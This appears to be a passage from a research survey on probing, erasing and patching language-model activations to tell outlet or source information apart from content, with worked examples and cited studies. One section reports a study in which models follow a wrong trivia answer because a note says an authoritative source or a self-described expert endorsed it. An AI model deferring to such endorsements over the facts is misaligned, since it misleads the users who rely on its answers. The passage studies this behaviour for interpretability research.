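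Fan and colleagues worked only with finished embeddings, so their study doesn't show at which layers source and content can be separated. To apply the same method inside a language model, a researcher could average each article's activations at every layer and fit a separate eraser for each layer, with the outlets as labels. On new articles, the researcher would use an outlet probe to check whether the erasure had worked, and topic probes trained before and after it to measure how much topic information was lost. Plotting this loss by layer would be one of several possible tests of overlap between source and content. Removing the same number of random directions would provide a baseline.

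The number of articles matters more here than for an ordinary probe, because the eraser has to estimate the whole covariance matrix. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only a few hundred articles, it could make the outlets' averages equal on the articles used to fit it but leave information about the outlet in new ones.

Testing whether the model uses the source also requires putting the altered activations back and running the remaining layers. Belrose and colleagues did this in BERT for parts of speech, one layer at a time. Erasure only mildly affected BERT's ability to predict missing words until layer 8, and affected it most at layer 11 of 12. Linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. The difference may arise because later layers can work out the part of speech again from the words after an early erasure. A model could recover an outlet in the same way, especially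 if the masthead is still in the text.

Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased the information at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer and apply it, pass the altered activations to the second layer, fit a new eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unaltered model would not be enough, because each erasure changes what the later layers receive.

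In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 6.9B, scrubbing raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57, well above the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than a baseline that ignores context, so the scrubbing must have disrupted other computations too. An experiment that erases information about a text's outlet would need to check for similar disruption before attributing a change in the model's output to the missing source.

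*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removes grammatical information from a small network, then checks whether the removal worked and whether other information survived. Word-for-word translation got only slightly worse, so most other information seems to have survived. The check on the removal is weaker, because a test sentence counted as correct only if a linear probe labelled every word in it correctly. The probe scored 0% after nearly every removal, but it could have done so while still labelling most individual words correctly.

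### Language as the closest case

No published study seems to have erased outlet, style or domain from a language model layer by layer. In the closest study, *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) erased language instead. They fitted LEACE at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, using 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages. The sentences were translations of one another, so language did not predict content. The equivalent for news would be many outlets' reports on the same events.

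Yamamoto and colleagues used LEACE to split Llama's activations into a removed part and a remaining part, then compared the two on new sentences. In the remaining part, translations of the same sentence were more similar to each other than different sentences in the same language were. In the removed part, sentences in the same language were almost identical regardless of their content. The researchers report this pattern across the model's layers, and it is what one would expect if language and content occupy largely separate directions.

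Erasure was less complete for six languages not used to fit the eraser. Their activations still clustered somewhat by language afterward. An eraser fitted to some newspapers might likewise miss part of what distinguishes others. It might also fail on a different version of the same model. After Yamamoto and colleagues trained Llama further, they fitted a new eraser at layer 12. The subspaces they compared for the old and new erasers differed by an average angle of about 40 degrees.

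Removing a label doesn't always affect how well a model matches content. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance, yet the models' success at finding the right text for an image changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. This would make sense if all the candidate texts were in the same language, because the language would add roughly the same amount to every similarity and leave their order unchanged. For the same reason, erasing the source should help most when a search covers several sources at once, as it did with the court summaries.

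Removing source information while keeping content is probably harder for outlets than for languages. Changing the language alters nearly every word, while two English newspapers share most of their vocabulary and differ in a limited number of habits. An outlet's average vector may therefore be close to the overall average, and small differences in the events each paper covers could easily outweigh the differences in style. An eraser fitted to outlet labels might remove mainly content unless the outlets' articles cover the same events.

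## What does it mean when source and content are readable at the same layers?

No published study seems to have trained separate probes for outlet and topic on the same articles at every layer, which would directly test whether source and content are readable at the same layers. Laubrock trained probes at every layer, but only to tell human from AI authorship. *FrenchNews-7* has the labels needed for such a study, a publisher and an editorial desk for each article, but its creators fine-tuned classifiers instead of probing layers.

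*Probe, Don't Prompt* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2026) comes closest to giving a layer profile for outlets. Poliakov and Shvai used 2,556 questions about the news, most of which name the outlets whose articles contain the answer, and trained probes to pick those outlets from a list of 49. The best layer was between 1 and 4 in all four models, which have 24 to 32 layers. Such early layers are to be expected when the source is stated. The outlet's name appeared word for word in 95.4% of cases, and searching the questions for the 49 names gave an F1 score of 0.957, compared with 0.963 to 0.970 for the probes. The study did not include a topic probe for comparison.

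How scores varied across layers also depended on which activation the probe used. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, scores were high and nearly constant across layers when the probe used the average over all tokens. With the last token, they peaked early, fell through the middle layers and recovered only at the final one. A researcher who probed for the outlet using the last token and for the topic using the average could therefore find a difference in depth that has nothing to do with source or content.

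### Comparing two profiles

Comparing the layers where the two profiles peak is simple but unreliable, because a small difference in accuracy can move a peak by several layers. In MDLM, a 12-layer diffusion model studied in *Steering Without Breaking*, the sentiment probe peaked at layer 8 and the topic probe at layer 11. Sentiment accuracy was 84.7% at layer 8 and 84.4% at layer 11, so the three-layer gap depends on a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

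The centre of mass uses the whole profile. It is the average layer number, weighted by the probe's accuracy aₗ at each layer l:

centre = Σₗ (l × aₗ) / Σₗ aₗ

Suppose a topic probe has accuracies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 at layers 0 to 4. The sum of the accuracies weighted by layer number is 8.4, and dividing by their unweighted sum, 3.8, puts the centre at 2.21. But with two equally common topics, random guessing would average 0.5 at every layer. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy moves the centre to 3.4 / 1.3, or 2.62. The table adds an outlet probe with the same accuracies in reverse order.

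| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Centre | Centre after subtracting chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.21 | 2.62 |
| Outlet | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.38 |

The centres are 0.42 layers apart on raw accuracy and 1.23 layers apart after correcting for chance. Raw accuracy makes the profiles look too similar because chance performance is the same at every layer, which pulls each centre towards the middle of the network. Here chance makes up 2.5 of the summed accuracy of 3.8. The pull also depends on the number of classes, so a raw comparison between eight outlets (chance 0.125) and two topics (chance 0.5) would distort the two profiles to different degrees. If a probe's accuracy is close to chance at every layer, however, the corrected centre can be unstable because its denominator is close to zero.

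In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) calculated centres from raw accuracy for probes that identify relations between words, such as synonyms and antonyms. With the first layer at 0 and the last at 1, the centres were near 0.5 for every relation in all three models, while the peaks varied in no consistent order. For synonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.72 across layers and reached only 0.74 at the best one. When accuracy varies this little between layers, the centre is near the middle wherever the peak is.

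Diera and Scherp also resampled their test examples and found broad confidence intervals for the peak layers. For outlet and topic, it would make sense to resample articles and recompute both profiles each time, which gives a confidence interval for the difference between their centres.

A single centre can also average over several signals that are clearest at different layers. *Layered Insights* (Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) found that different layers of its authorship model specialised in different features of style, and that using all the layers helped on new kinds of text. If an outlet's distinctive vocabulary is easiest to read at layer 2 and its distinctive way of building an argument is easiest to read at layer 20, the centre might fall at layer 11, where neither is clearest.

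### Identical profiles with nothing in common

Suppose the relevant part of an activation consists of two numbers, o and t. On average, o is +a for outlet A and −a for outlet B, and t is +a for politics and −a for sport. Each number has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both outlets publish the same mix of topics. The best outlet probe uses only the sign of o, and the best topic probe uses only the sign of t. Both are right with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

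If a is 0, 0.52, 1.28, 1.28 and 0.84 at layers 0 to 4, both probes have accuracies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so their profiles have the same peak and centre. But the outlet probe's weights are (1, 0) and the topic probe's are (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Setting o to zero would reduce the outlet probe to guessing without affecting the topic probe.

Now suppose the model stores only one number, the sum of an outlet score (+1 for A, −1 for B) and a topic score (+1 for politics, −1 for sports). A political article from A gets 2, a sports article from B gets −2, and the other two combinations get 0. Both probes would use the sign of this number and guess at random when it is 0, so each would be right 75% of the time. If that happened at every layer, the profiles would again be identical, but erasing the number would remove both the outlet and the topic information.

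Matching profiles are therefore compatible with completely separate representations and with completely shared ones.

### Other reasons for the overlap

Probes for many properties are most accurate in the middle of a network, so two probes can peak at similar layers even if the properties they detect have no special connection. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed nine language models on 24 classification tasks, reading activations at eight points within each layer. At the best reading point, average accuracy peaked about 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and about halfway through the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. An outlet probe and a topic probe that both peak 60% of the way through a model may just be following this pattern. Probing an unrelated property of the same articles, such as the tense of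 the opening sentence, would help to test this.

The middle-layer advantage was small in the residual stream. Reading it at 60% depth instead of at the last layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. At the same depth, Odonnat and colleagues also read a rescaled copy of the residual stream just before the feed-forward network. Accuracy there was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than in the residual stream at the end of the layer, although only the rescaling and one feed-forward step separate the two. In eight of the nine models, switching between these two points changed accuracy more than moving from the last layer to 60% depth. Two profiles are therefore comparable only if both probes read the same point within the layer.

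Two profiles can also overlap because the model keeps information it has already extracted. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how they vary. In four of five 32-layer models, this dimension was high from about layer 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, the high phase came later. During this phase, probes for surface properties such as sentence length got worse, while probes for grammar and coherence reached or approached their best scores. Those scores stayed fairly constant through the later layers.

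Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model passes this information on because it helps predict the next token. If so, an outlet probe and a topic probe might both be accurate from layer 12 to layer 30 even though the model computed the topic at layer 5 and the outlet at layer 11. This difference would be visible in the layers where each probe's accuracy first rises, but not in the long overlap.

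Ceiling effects make the problem worse. If both probes score 99% from layer 3 onwards, a handful of articles determines where they peak. More outlets, shorter excerpts or fewer training articles would make the task harder and might reveal differences between layers.

Finally, the outlet probe may be reading the topic. In the earlier corpus, politics makes up 80% of outlet A's articles and 20% of outlet B's, with sport as the rest. Suppose an outlet probe uses only the topic, and can tell the topic correctly with probability q at a given layer. It names the right outlet if it gets the topic right and the article fits the outlet's usual pattern, or if it gets the topic wrong and the article breaks the pattern. As long as its errors don't depend on the outlet, this gives

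outlet accuracy = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Given the topic accuracies in the table, the outlet probe scores 0.50, 0.62, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.68. Each score is 60% as far above chance as the corresponding topic score, so the two profiles peak at the same layers and have the same corrected centre, 2.62. A perfect match between outlet and topic profiles can therefore indicate confounded labels.

Content can reveal a lot about a source. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received only the title and abstract of recent papers on language processing and had to name one senior and one early-career researcher working on the topic. For 53% of the 34 papers, at least one of the two was a co-author. When the model received only five keywords, the figure was 12%. An abstract also contains some of the authors' style, so the 53% isn't due to topic alone. The model did better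 still when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it.

### Tests that go beyond the profiles

Several tests can help distinguish shared representations from separate ones. They are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, although the last is best used alongside the others.

The angle between the two probes' directions is the easiest to calculate. For one outlet direction w and one topic direction v, its cosine is

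cos θ = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

With several outlets and topics, each probe has a subspace instead of a single direction. The researcher then compares the two subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair within each subspace, and so on.

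A near-zero cosine between outlet and topic probes is weak evidence of separation, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Noise in probe weights estimated from only a few hundred articles also pushes cosines towards zero. The cosine between two outlet probes trained on separate halves of the data is a useful baseline. If that is only 0.3, a cosine of 0.25 between outlet and topic would suggest that their directions overlap substantially.

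A transfer test checks whether the outlet probe depends on the topic. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) describes a general procedure that divides texts into topics, trains a probe on one topic, and compares its scores on unseen texts from that topic with its scores on texts from the others. A large drop on the other topics means the probe relies on topic. Repeating this at every layer would show at which layers an outlet probe trained on politics also works on sport.

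Good transfer by AUC shows that the outlet has a consistent direction across topics, but not that this direction is free of topic information. In the example with a single number, political articles score 2 for outlet A and 0 for outlet B, so a probe trained on politics would place its threshold at 1. Sports articles score 0 for A and −2 for B, so the probe would assign them all to B, for an accuracy of 50%. Its AUC would still be a perfect 1, because it would rank every sports article from A above every one from B.

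Researchers can test the overlap more directly by erasing the outlet with LEACE at each layer and then reading the topic, especially if they also do the reverse. Topic accuracy would stay the same in the example with two separate numbers but fall to 50% in the example with one shared number. The test works only if the outlets publish the same mix of topics.

None of this shows what the model uses. For that, a researcher can patch only the part of an activation that lies in the outlet subspace:

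h(patched) = h + P(h(donor) − h)

Here P is the projection onto the outlet subspace, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. Liao and Cao replaced whole activations, so their equal transfer for outlet and evidence could not show whether the two share a subspace. Restricting the patch to the outlet subspace would help answer that question. If patching it between two pages with the same outlet but different evidence also changed the credibility answer, the representations of outlet and evidence would overlap in a way that affects the output.

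Steering can reveal overlaps that nobody thought to probe for. If adding the outlet direction also changes the topic of the generated text, or damages its grammar or factual accuracy, the direction probably affects more than the outlet. But adding any large enough vector garbles the output, so a fair test compares these effects with those of a random vector of the same length.

### Writing style and a sign-off name

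In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found two signals that peak at the same layer. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used more features that linguists associate with women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. They also added an instruction to sign off with a name common among women or among men. The style resembles an unstated source and the name resembles a stated one, although neither identifies an outlet.

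In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, both probes were most accurate at layer 5, where the probe for style was right 98.8% of the time and the probe for the name's gender 71.7%. The shared peak means little for style, because that probe already scored 96.2% at layer 1 and stayed above 96.0% through the last layer. The name probe had a clearer peak, scoring 61% to 68% at most later layers.

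Van Koevering and Field interpret the shared layer in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say in their summary that names and style occupy the same representational space, which suggests shared mechanisms. But when they discuss the probes, they say the two are probably in "largely orthogonal subspaces" because they hardly interact. Both interpretations are consistent with names and style peaking at the same layer.

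The evidence for independence is that probes read style about equally well in both groups of prompts, reaching 97.8% with women's names and 97.6% with men's names. The style also changed the model's replies, while the name had virtually no effect on them. But each group of names had its own probes. Training on one group and testing on the other would have shown whether the style direction is the same in both, and measuring the angle between the style and name directions would have tested the claim of orthogonality.

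It is puzzling that all the probes were at chance at layer 0, because they used an average over tokens. At that layer, such an average works much like a count of each word in the text, and the two styles use different words. Chance performance would make more sense if the probes used a single token at the end of the prompt, which is the same in every prompt. The exact shape of the early profile may therefore be unreliable.

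The researchers also patched in activations from the other version of a request, one layer at a time. The model's output changed most when they patched the first eight layers, and somewhat less at later layers. Each patch replaced everything that differed between the two prompts, so this test can't isolate style from other differences in wording. Steering along the style direction at layer 5 made the model hedge more, but the text was coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. The researchers conclude that style is entangled with features the model needs for fluent writing.

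The experiment supports the claim that a model can represent two cues at the same layers even when only one of them affects its replies. It does not show whether the cues are in perpendicular subspaces.

### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

The angle can also mislead in the opposite direction. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave language models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. The note cited either "the verified source" or a user who claimed to be a domain expert. They calculated how each kind of note shifted the model's average activation. The cosine between the two shifts ranged from 0.90 to 0.99, so the angle alone would suggest that the model represents both endorsements the same way.

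They then removed one direction v at a time from the activations by replacing each activation h with h − (h · v)v. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the models followed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
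| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly affected the model's response to the endorsement that direction came from. The result is less clear in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra left OLMo 2 out of their causal claim because removing a control direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to the source about as much as removing the source direction did.

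Two nearly parallel shifts can have different effects. Suppose the source note shifts the activation by s = (10, 1) and the user note shifts it by u = (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share the large component (10, 0) and differ only in the second number. If later layers use the second number to set how much weight the endorsement gets, the cosine gives almost no information about the effect on the answer.

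Kumar and Chopra isolated this difference with a second intervention. They calculated the shared part and subtracted its direction from the difference between the shifts:

m = (s + u) / 2

d = (s − u) − (the part of s − u that lies along m)

In the example, m is (10, 0) and d is (0, 2), so adding a multiple of d to the note's activations doesn't change their component along the shared direction. On 512 new questions per model, pushing the source note's activations towards the user note's removed 55% to 61% of the gap in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer. Pushing the user note's activations towards the source note's raised that preference by a similar amount. The effect appeared with three different wordings, and patches at random positions had almost no effect.

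This second result is stronger because removing a whole direction also deletes whatever the activation contained along it before the note was added, which could affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the note. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer and the smaller part represents who endorsed it, but they call this an interpretation rather than a finding.

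They also checked whether removing a related direction for authority had side effects, and found no loss of accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, too few to rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points.

The case supports considering more than the overall angle between two directions. If the directions for outlet and topic had a cosine of 0.95, the small remaining difference could still be enough for the model to treat them separately. The case doesn't show how a model separates source from content, because both notes are attributions and the endorsed answer is the same.

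### Signs of sound method and valid statistics

Pradhan and Goley's probes gave clearly different profiles for a claim's method and its statistics. In the four-person chats, the probes at layer 8 could detect whether the method sounded legitimate, but could hardly detect whether the statistics were possible. Across all 64 layers, the score for method peaked early and then declined, while the score for statistics stayed near chance. Once the model had written out its reasoning, the AUC for method had fallen by about 0.2, to 0.64 for Qwen and 0.71 for OLMo.

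These scores measure transfer between subject areas, so the decline may mean that the information about method becomes more specific to each subject rather than that the model loses it. Likewise, a score near chance for the statistics shows that the probes found no direction shared across subjects, but each subject might still have its own.

The two comparisons also differ in how much of the text changes. Claims with legitimate and illegitimate methods describe entirely different analyses, while claims with possible and impossible statistics share the same description and, in the public health example, differ by only two characters. Some of the gap between the profiles may exist because the larger change is easier to detect. But that can't explain the whole gap, since probes did separate the statistics when the model saw a claim by itself.

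On those isolated claims, a probe trained on public health ranked the customer-retention claims backwards, with an AUC of 0. The two subjects appear to share an axis but use it with opposite signs, so comparing angles without their sign would mistakenly count this as a shared representation of validity.

To test which signals affect the estimate, Pradhan and Goley added noise to the tokens that describe the method and statistics, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In Qwen, restoring these tokens had the largest effect in the lower layers, while restoring the final position had the largest effect in the upper ones. The effects across layers were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics.

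This supports the view that a sign of good evidence and the quality of the evidence can have different layer profiles, and that the model's answer can depend on the sign rather than the quality. A probe trained on articles labelled only as well or badly supported could therefore show the layer profile of academic-sounding language, even if the labels were correct.
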